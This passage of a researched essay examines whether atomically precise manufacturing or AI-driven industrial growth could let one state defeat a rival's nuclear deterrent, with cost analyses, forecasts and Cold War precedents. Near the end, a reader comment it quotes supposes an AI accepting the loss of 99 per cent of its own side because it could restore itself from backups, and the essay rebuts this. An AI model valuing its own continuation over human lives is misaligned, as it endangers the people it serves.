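The growth would be easy to hide at first. With Snodin's three-day doubling time, the machines would weigh only about a tonne on day 30. By day 60 they would need gigawatts of power, and any interceptors would have to be launched into orbit in full view. A rival might therefore see nothing for years and then have only weeks to respond. Sabotage devices would give the rival less warning than interceptors, since they would not need large tonnages or launches.

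By 2014, Phoenix had changed his mind and thought the safest approach was an open effort by academics and hobbyists, because it would be more gradual and less likely to give one country a large lead. But if the work were open, every government would also know how close the others were to the technology, which is dangerous in a different way.

### If rivals act before the machines exist

A country may fear a rival's research long before it produces anything. In a 1991 scenario by Drexler and two co-authors, in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, Japan leads the race to build assemblers that are still being designed, and Europe is already hostile to its progress. Aird and Aldred suggest that merely expecting APM could weaken strategic stability. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to mutual assured destruction if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-copying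 machines within a year, or if Russia heard the same about the United States. He was not confident that society would survive such a prospect.

The weakness of early tools is not very reassuring and may even make matters worse. A country that believes its missiles will protect it only until a rival's machines mature has a reason to act before they do. Phoenix thought a state might attack another that was about to gain APM, to destroy its technological base or force it to accept intrusive surveillance.

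Like any other first strike, a nuclear attack on a rival's promising laboratory would leave the rival's submarines able to retaliate, so only a government that expected to lose everything otherwise would take the risk. Sabotage, assassination or a limited strike on the laboratory would carry less risk. Early machines would also depend on a few special plants, which would make those plants attractive targets. A war could therefore begin over machines that were nowhere near able to prevent retaliation. Gubrud considered the fear of a rival's lead the most compelling reason to expect an arms race, even though he thought such a lead would probably never happen.

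### Doubts about feasibility and dates

Many scientists have doubted that APM is possible. A 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. Open Philanthropy notes that the report seemed to address Drexler's older idea of the assembler more than his later factory designs. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet predict such systems' speed, error rates or efficiency, which determine a doubling time.

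Individual critics have made narrower objections. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thinks the method could work with only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, another British physicist, doubts that soft machines made from biological molecules could build the hard, dry ones Drexler wants, though he could not rule it out. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued with Drexler in print, but nobody Open Philanthropy consulted thought their exchange had settled the question.

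Forecasts have moved further into the future. In 2003 Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and perhaps within one, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). The first decade passed without it, and the three decades end in 2033. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson guessed that it would take another 100 to 300 years.

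In 2022, Snodin gave the most detailed set of estimates, which he called rough and unstable. "Advanced nanotechnology" in the table is his broader term for any nanoscale technology that could manufacture about as well as consequential APM.

| Question | Snodin's estimate in 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Is consequential APM possible in principle? | 5–25% |
| Is advanced nanotechnology possible in principle? | 20–70% |
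| Median arrival date for advanced nanotechnology, if possible | about 2110 |
| Will it arrive by 2040? | 4–5% |
| Will it arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first? | 1–2% |

He judged that researchers had covered perhaps 10 per cent of the distance in 35 years, and expected many years of obvious progress before anyone finished. Such slow development would give rivals time to adapt, as Yudkowsky's story requires. Snodin named a few ways development could be much faster, most of which involve AI.

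Snodin defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He put the chance of its arrival by 2040 at 16 per cent, the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 50 per cent, and the chance that such AI would then develop it by 2040 at 40 per cent. Multiplied together, these come to about 3 per cent, which is most of his total of 4 to 5 per cent. Raising the first figure to 50 per cent would raise the product to 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* still cites Snodin's total, and adds that automating scientific research could bring the technology much sooner.

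## Forecasts of AI-run research and industry

AI might give one state a large production advantage well before anyone builds a nanofactory. It could make ordinary satellites, drones and interceptors cheaper to design, and might later run the factories that produce them. Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s depends mainly on cheaper design. Researchers who study a possible "industrial explosion" expect robots to replace factory workers too, so industry could grow without needing more people.

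### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale argues that an attacker must meet six requirements at once, and that each has so far been physically possible but too expensive. If AI cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, a state with a large lead could pay for several enormous projects at the same time.

| Requirement | What Pimpale expects the attacker to use | An obstacle |
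| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent launch on warning | Submarine missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, and hacking to confuse the warning system | The rival may put its forces on alert first |
| Destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites to find them, and underwater drones to follow them | A slow, deep submarine leaves no wake that radar can detect |
| Destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Decoys, tunnels and movement while the missile is in flight |
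| Destroy silos | Fast and very accurate missiles | The silos may be empty by then |
| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Many missiles fired from one place |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Small warheads that would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions | Leaders may still refuse |

Pimpale's longer analysis treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the easiest kind to carry out. National leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, while missiles from nearby submarines could arrive in under ten. But the attack would require months of preparation by several military services. If the plan leaked, the rival would probably move its launchers and submarines out of their bases.

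Pimpale illustrates how AI could reverse the economics of missile defence with a hypothetical enemy missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, it would make sense to build more of them. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction in the forecast would only make the two prices equal. The example also assumes one interceptor per missile, while a constellation in orbit needs from dozens to more than a thousand for each one.

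### Whether hardware would become ten times cheaper

Pimpale's main evidence comes from the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American companies that launch satellites.

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers, plus propellant, test sites and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Almost entirely office work |
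| Direct cost of products and launches | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and bought-in parts |

If AI eliminated the first two categories of costs, the companies would still have to pay the third, the direct costs, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require the direct costs to fall three- to fivefold.

Pimpale replies that the direct costs include much engineering done by suppliers. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. If half of the direct costs go on bought-in parts, and these become cheaper in the same proportion as the finished product, the total cost would fall by a factor of about 3 to 5.5. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to replace many of the production engineers, or factories would have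 to become much more efficient.

Large orders would provide part of the saving even without AI. A star tracker is expensive because its makers spread the cost of design and testing over few sales. The $13.1 billion for developing and testing the Next Generation Interceptor comes to more than $600 million per interceptor if 21 are built, but $131,000 if 100,000 are built. At the scale Pimpale has in mind, most of the cost would be in production, which cheaper design would do least to reduce.

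By Pimpale's figures, AI would reduce the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, but the silo that holds it would still cost $21 million, mostly for labour and materials. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, a little less than fourfold. Pimpale suggests keeping several interceptors together to avoid building a silo for each.

The other evidence is a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors that ranks industries by how much of their work AI might affect. Aerospace manufacturing scores higher than 70 per cent of industries, about the same as real estate. The index does not measure savings, and a high score need not imply large ones, since automating the work of estate agents would not make houses ten times cheaper.

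Even so, a superpower might not need a tenfold saving. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each and a future launch price of $100 a kilogram. The total would be around $290 billion at today's launch price of about $1,600 a kilogram and the very low hardware price that Lair and colleagues used. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence and could afford that over several years. But Pimpale assumes that stopping each missile in a rapid salvo takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so 100,000 could stop ten missiles, and a single submarine carries 10 to 20 by Pimpale's count.

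### Design and physical work in late 2026

AI has advanced furthest in software. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) wrote in August that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. He also wrote that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was so good at hacking that the US government temporarily restricted its export. Pimpale's longer analysis had forecast that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That is more than three working days, so this part of the forecast is coming true years early, although a weapons programme would need a much higher success rate.

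There is less evidence about AI designing hardware. Pimpale reports that Anthropic is training its models in electrical engineering and that it demonstrated 3D modelling when it released Claude Fable 5. Earlier in 2026, Pimpale described the leading models as poor at physical reasoning but expected them to improve quickly once companies paid for suitable training data. That assessment may already be out of date.

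Automation of physical work is further behind. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. This is progress towards flexible factory work, but it is far from building a guidance unit or mixing rocket propellant. The robots at BMW's plant did a single task that engineers had spent months preparing.

Even perfect design software would not eliminate the time needed for physical experiments. If a new interceptor took three years to design and two to build and flight-test, the project would still take two years even if AI made the design instantaneous. Pimpale accepts this limit and names mass production as the main technical uncertainty, because much of what skilled factory workers know has never been written down.

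### Physical limits and countermeasures

Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that AI could help an attacker search. It could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, or go through satellite images that are now too numerous for human analysts to examine. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might reduce the area where a mobile launcher could be hiding by orders of magnitude, and therefore the number of warheads needed to destroy it.

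But software cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor, and the rival would respond to being tracked. Many possible responses, such as hanging nets over roads or driving the launchers faster, need no advanced AI. A state that expects others to watch its missile tests could alter them so that the recordings mislead an enemy's software. In a crisis, it could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

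AI may also help the side that is hiding its forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. Winter-Levy also cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale concedes that Stefanick may be right about the technology, but questions whether both sides would have it, because Pimpale expects an AI lead to put one side many years ahead.

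Rodriguez (2026), in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, summarises Winter-Levy and Lalwani's position by imagining a first strike that is 95 per cent effective, after which the surviving 5 per cent could still do vast damage. By January 2026 estimates, that is about 90 of Russia's deployed warheads or 31 from China's stockpile. If missile defences then stopped nine-tenths of the Russian warheads, about nine would get through.

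Winter-Levy acknowledged that some strategists see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and that American policy has long aimed to limit damage in this way. The attacker in Pimpale's scenario could also accept an imperfect strike if its interceptors were good enough. But attacking would still be a gamble. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president could test that claim only by starting a war.

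Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, offer a different reason for doubt. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most work as well as people can. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are simple by modern standards. The first ones contained no computer, and today's are not connected to networks through which an enemy could hack them directly. This helps protect the bombs, but it does less to protect the rest of a retaliating force. Goldstein and Salib accept that an attacker might still hack the systems that carry launch orders, and a bomb's simplicity doesn't make the truck carrying it harder to find.

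They also expect threatened states to accept a higher risk of accidental war. A government might delegate launch authority, or build a version of the Soviet Perimeter system that fires unless it regularly receives a coded signal. A desperate state could threaten to wreck the climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an account of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, adds that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems may remove steps from the launch procedure.

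### Whether the defender can keep up

Winter-Levy is mainly uncertain about whether AI will produce military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt, which would endanger deterrence. This could happen because AI improves very quickly or because governments respond slowly. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that earlier weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to protect themselves. It concludes that if the United States had acquired a modern ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both sides would have been tempted to strike first.

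Pimpale's estimates of construction times suggest how such a gap might open. They already allow for substantial help from AI.

| Project | Estimated time |
| --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance satellites | At least one or two years |
| A system that locates submarines | Two to four years |
| Missile defence against a weakened retaliation | Three to five years |
| New submarines | Five to seven years at best |

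On these figures, an attacker could finish its search network before the defender had a quieter submarine. The defender would have to rely on quicker measures, such as decoys, more missiles or keeping more of its submarines at sea. The attacker's armed forces would also need time to test the new equipment and learn to use it. Winter-Levy expects this to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

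Winter-Levy expects rivals to notice if a state fills the ocean with sensors or builds a huge missile defence, but thinks they might not notice if it uses AI to analyse data it already collects. Pimpale suggests an attacker might disguise some of the equipment, for example by adapting communication satellites to work as radars, but does not think anyone could hide a large field of interceptors.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop its own AI. The essay predicts that China will keep its deterrent because it has a domestic AI industry, and that small nuclear powers will be the most vulnerable. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and the essay predicts that its economy and conventional forces will become so obsolete that the state risks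 political collapse.

That would be a serious defeat for Russia, but it would not result from losing its ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times richer than North Korea but still have little power to coerce it. Goldstein and Salib write that nuclear weapons might still protect a country's own territory even if a rival with better AI won every proxy war elsewhere.

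### Industry that builds its own workers

Today, a company that builds more factories must also find people to work in them. In Binder's forecast, robots remove this limit. He assumes that AI can do any remote job a person can, and argues that it could then control robots well enough to do physical work. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

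Binder then estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium. Other tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could expand together if they reinvested their output in more capacity. He finds that the economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

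The calculation assumes no new technology, which probably makes it too cautious for later years. Binder also considers several bottlenecks. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth only a little. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

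Growth would be slower in the early years because there would be so few robots. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four years. He does not think AGI is close, and says that attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Industry-wide averages can hide a shortage of a single part, such as seekers for missiles. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked for such shortages among robot makers. They estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. That growth started from a tiny base, whereas output of ordinary robotic arms takes about eight years to double. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would limit production to about 500,000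 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could make 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 million to 10 million if the supply of reducers grew quickly. These figures mostly leave out robots building other robots, which would matter more once many robots were working. A new factory takes six to nine months to build at best in China, but two years or more in most Western countries. Pimpale puts the American lead in AI at about seven months, so slower construction could erase that lead before the first extra factory opened.

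Some researchers expect much faster growth later. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. They discuss doubling times as short as a week and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

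### When greater output could end deterrence

The advantage from a head start depends on the doubling time. The table shows this advantage for a state that begins one year before an otherwise equal rival. The first four rows use Binder's figures, and the two-month row is for comparison.

| Stage of growth | Doubling time | Leader's capacity compared with the follower's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity in the first years | 4 years | 1.2 times |
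| Automated economy without fossil fuels | 2 years | 1.4 times |
| Automated economy reinvesting half its output | 20 months | 1.5 times |
| Automated economy reinvesting everything | 1 year | 2 times |
| A much faster economy | 2 months | 64 times |
| The fastest growth Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 1 week | So large that energy or materials would run out first |

Twice the capacity would be a great advantage in a conventional war, but it would not be enough for missile defence against a rival that responded. By Lair and colleagues' figures, stopping one more Chinese silo missile costs about 53 times as much as the missile. If both states devoted equal shares of their industry to this contest, the leader would need about 53 times the follower's capacity, or nearly six doublings. If capacity doubled every year, the leader would need to be almost six years ahead. A one-year lead would be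 enough only if capacity doubled about every two months, far faster than Binder forecasts.

A follower short of plutonium might respond less effectively, which supports the essay's view that small nuclear powers have the most to fear.

An attacker would not need an enormous amount of equipment by industrial standards. The 23,400 interceptors in the earlier example would weigh about 16,700 tonnes. A daily search for submarines might take 100,000 underwater drones, while the world's factories made about 16 million drones of other kinds in 2025. A large state could probably build this many interceptors and drones early in an industrial explosion, or even without one.

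AI-run factories could make enough of a product, which the first molecular machines could not. Their early products would still fall short if they could not detect a quiet submarine or distinguish a warhead from a decoy, and a rival would have several years to watch them being built. The danger would be greatest if AI had already solved the detection problem and the factories only had to copy a proven design.

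Automation might also change how much damage a state considers unacceptable. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI could accept losing 99 per cent of its own side, because it could restore itself from backups and rebuild. The author replied that a state that cared about its citizens would still be easy to threaten. Robots could rebuild a city's factories after a nuclear attack, but they could not bring back the people killed.

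### Sabotaging a rival's AI programme

A state that expects to lose this race might try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states have reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first by secretly disrupting the training of new models and, in the extreme, by attacking data centres. They reason that a rival that succeeds may be able to find hidden missiles or block retaliation, and that one that fails may lose control of an AI that threatens everyone.

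Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, let rivals see more of what happens inside data centres, and place those centres far from cities.

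The analogy is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a government considering sabotage must judge whether a rival's research is about to become dangerous, and could easily act too early or too late. Pimpale argues that sabotage is useful only early on, since destroying a data centre does nothing about satellites and interceptors already in orbit. But that early, the lagging state would have little evidence that its deterrent was in danger.

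Sabotage might also achieve less than Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Pimpale's longer analysis describes unconfirmed reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance disrupted colleagues' training runs for months in 2024. A government could presumably do more damage than one intern, but the reported disruption depended partly on poor security. False information planted on the internet would probably have little effect, because AI companies test their data and correct many faults later in training. A lagging state may also gain more from stealing a rival's methods than from damaging its computers. Pimpale thinks leaks from American companies currently help China enough to make stealing the better choice.

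Open attacks are riskier. A missile attack on a data centre in the United States or China, like a strike on a rival's APM laboratory, could provoke nuclear retaliation, so a state that still trusts its own deterrent has little reason to try it.

A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that a state with a growing lead would agree to one, and expects it to demand harsher terms each year. The longer analysis suggests that the leader could make its promises more credible by placing some of its military technology in escrow, to be released to the weaker state if the leader broke the agreement. The weaker state would need to be sure that the technology was real and would still be useful when it arrived. As a more modest first step, Lalwani recommends that governments stop describing AI as a wonder weapon that the winner of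 a race will own.

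## The historical record of earlier leaps in weapons and production

Scenarios in which advanced manufacturing ends deterrence usually assume that a state with a large lead would use it and that its rival would not respond in time. The United States led the Soviet Union by a wide margin several times between 1945 and the 1980s, so the Cold War provides a few cases for testing both assumptions.

### The American monopoly

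The first atomic bombs are the closest precedent for an early-generation manufacturing tool. Only the United States had them, but it could make very few. Norris, Cochran and Arkin attribute this to scarce materials and laborious production methods. Just over a month after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. At the time, the country had enough material for one or two. In yearly counts, the stockpile first exceeded 123 bombs in 1949 and 466 in 1952.

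The warhead totals up to 1961 and all the figures for explosive power come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). The last two warhead totals come from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

| Year | American warheads | Explosive power (megatons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
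| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 |

Fewer bombs were ready for use than even the small early stockpile figures suggest. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

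American planners doubted that so few bombs could win a war. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *More Bang for the Buck* describes a 1948 plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities in thirty days, although the United States had only 50 bombs that year. The planners expected to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. In May 1949 a military committee reported that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union and might make its people more willing to fight.

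Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved that December. The Chiefs expected to lose Western Europe despite the atomic bombing. They would then try to hold Britain and North Africa and fight their way back onto the continent, much as the Allies had in 1944.

### The debate over preventive war

Some American officers and officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could threaten the United States with atomic bombs. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces their reasoning to older theories of air power. Since no defence could stop every bomber, destroying the enemy's bombers first seemed safest. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs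 marked the recommendation for President Truman's attention and did not argue against it.

Others argued publicly for preventive war. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive attack in an interview, and the head of the Air Force dismissed him. Truman later rejected the idea, writing that war prevents only peace.

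The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, gives several reasons for rejecting preventive war. An atomic attack would be powerful but would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant, and even a victorious United States would struggle to create a stable international order afterwards. The paper accepts striking first only if a Soviet attack is under way or about to begin. It adds that the United States is not prepared to use its atomic superiority to threaten the Soviet Union into an agreement.

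If Truman held back mainly because bombs were scarce, a state whose early manufacturing technology was more productive might not hold back. American restraint outlasted the shortage, which is some evidence against scarcity as the main reason. The United States had 1,703 warheads in 1954, when President Eisenhower told reporters that there were moral, political and other reasons to reject preventive war. But by then the Soviet Union had bombs too, so fear of retaliation may have replaced scarcity as a reason for caution.

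American restraint did not extend to a war already under way. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which could not respond in kind, within a month of its first nuclear test. The American monopoly is therefore much stronger evidence about whether a state with a lead will start a war than about what it will do in a war it is already fighting.

Two weeks after Hiroshima, without waiting to see what Truman would do, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 20 months behind its own schedule but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. In the meantime, Stalin strengthened air defences and kept an army that could push the Western powers out of Europe. Holloway argues that the American bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any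 concession would invite more pressure.

Older weapons gave Stalin some protection before he had the atomic bomb. Today's nuclear powers would be in a stronger position than he was if a rival built the first nanofactory or self-expanding robot factory, because several of them already have missile submarines at sea.

### Twenty warheads a day

The American shortage of bombs ended in the 1950s. The stockpile grew from 2,422 warheads in 1955 to 22,229 in 1961, doubling on average in just under two years. In 1960 the United States built at least 7,178 warheads, or about 20 a day. At that rate it could have built the entire 1949 arsenal in nine days. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the country has built about 66,500 warheads in all, more than twice as many as it ever had at once.

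New factories account for only part of this growth. Between 1954 and 1957 the number of warheads roughly tripled, but their total explosive power rose about 50-fold because many of the new warheads were hydrogen bombs. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, thermonuclear designs also needed less plutonium or uranium per bomb, which greatly sped up production. A shortage of these materials may therefore limit an arsenal less than it first appears to, if designers can find ways to use less. But the United States took more than a decade to get from its first bomb to production on this scale.

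The Soviet nuclear arsenal was much smaller than the American one. Holloway puts the Soviet stockpile at about 3,300 warheads in 1962, roughly an eighth of the American total, and counts 108 long-range land- and submarine-based missiles against 347 American ones. In the 1950s an American first strike might have destroyed a large part of the Soviet long-range force. But neither side believed it could escape retaliation by striking first, and even a few hydrogen bombs could do terrible damage. In 1954 Winston Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would kill several million people in London.

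American officials also feared during some of these years that their own country was falling behind. In 1955 Air Force analysts expected the Soviet bomber fleet to outgrow the American one by a wide margin before long, and after the launch of Sputnik in 1957 many Americans feared a Soviet lead in missiles. Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting. By the summer of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Mistaken belief in a rival's lead can therefore drive an arms race for several years, especially when the rival is secretive.

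### Superiority in the Berlin and Cuban crises

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, which Soviet and East German forces surrounded. Eisenhower insisted that a war in Europe could not stay conventional, and Khrushchev let the deadline pass. He set another in June 1961, and President Kennedy also refused. Kennedy's government considered a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) describes a Joint Chiefs report from the same crisis on the huge destruction a nuclear war over Berlin would have caused. Khrushchev settled for building the Berlin Wall.

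The following year Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Holloway thinks he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but wanted even more to improve the Soviet position against the United States. If so, American superiority helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

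The United States kept West Berlin and got the missiles out of Cuba, but it could not prevent either challenge and had to make concessions to end the Cuban crisis. Scholars disagree about how much its larger arsenal contributed. In a 2013 study of crises between nuclear-armed states, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. He reasoned that a state expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks. Also in 2013, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published a study of military threats since 1918, which found that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing opponents to give something up.

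In 1982, six of Kennedy's former advisers, including Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor in the Cuban missile crisis. They credited the conventional forces that the United States could quickly assemble nearby. The advisers had a personal stake in the question, but their point about conventional forces is hard to dismiss. Berlin fits Kroenig's view better, since the Soviet Union had overwhelming conventional strength there and still backed down. But Khrushchev was also the one demanding change, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's results suggest that such demands are hard to enforce with nuclear threats.

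Leaders at the time drew confident lessons from weak evidence. Eisenhower believed that hints of nuclear attack had ended the Korean War, though Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death mattered more. Khrushchev concluded that his missile threats had ended the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956, but most historians give much more credit to American financial pressure. Governments that overestimate the effect of their threats may take greater risks in later crises.

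### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

The United States' lead in tracking Soviet forces was harder to see than its lead in warheads. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* calls the results "important and under-appreciated" and concludes that retaliatory forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, infers that intelligence is no obstacle to a disarming strike, which is more than the paper claims.

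The United States did plan to use this lead if war came. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe how the US Navy of the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to pressure Soviet leaders in a crisis or early in a global war. As in 1945, American leaders were much more willing to use an advantage in wartime than to start a war because they had one.

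The Soviet Union sent its first large class of modern missile submarines to sea in the late 1960s. About five years later, it fielded longer-range missiles that let newer submarines stay near home. Soviet designers had begun work on these missiles in the mid-1960s, so they were not purely a response to American tracking of Soviet submarines.

The Soviet Union took longer to make its submarines quieter. John Walker, an American sailor, sold it naval codes from the late 1960s and is widely thought to have helped it learn how closely the Americans were following its submarines. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, which could cut smoother and therefore quieter propellers. American officials blamed the sale for much of the later reduction in submarine noise, but some Soviet submarines were much quieter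 before the machines arrived. In this case, a better production tool helped the side that was trying to hide its submarines.

The speed of the Soviet response to American tracking of mobile missiles is harder to measure, because too much of the record is secret to establish when the United States became good at finding them. Soviet work on disguising launchers as ordinary lorries, however, dates from the 1980s.

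### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced plans for a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to prevent them from retaliating after an American first strike. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars.

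Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. A Soviet commission concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely to enter service before about 2000. The Soviet arms industry still saw a chance to get money for a similar programme, which the government approved in July 1985. Most of the programme's projects already existed. The most spectacular was an orbiting laser station, and in May 1987 a mock-up of it failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Political leaders had already cancelled most of the mock-up's planned experiments to avoid harming arms control talks.

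In July 1987 Soviet planners presented a cheaper response, which included missiles that burned out faster, rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, or carried gliding warheads. One design fitted a heavy missile with eight separate second stages, which would turn one target into eight while the engines were still burning. The planners expected this to reduce the payload only slightly. They also wanted simple weapons for attacking the shield's satellites, and discussed putting as many as 100 of them on missiles in ordinary silos. Most of these projects used proven technology.

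The Soviet Union never put the missile measures into service, saving them in case arms control failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. Podvig argues that having a plan still gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI and to negotiate reductions in their own missiles. The Soviet Union flew a gliding warhead twice in 1990 and put an improved anti-satellite weapon into service in April 1991, eight years after Reagan's speech.

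By 1990 the American plan relied on Brilliant Pebbles, the small orbiting interceptors that Canavan and Teller defended, rather than on lasers. With the Cold War ending, President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal in 1991 to stopping a limited attack of up to 200 warheads. The Clinton administration closed the SDI office in 1993 and cancelled Brilliant Pebbles without deploying any. Cost, technical difficulty and the disappearance of the Soviet Union all contributed to the program's end, so it cannot be attributed to Soviet countermeasures alone.

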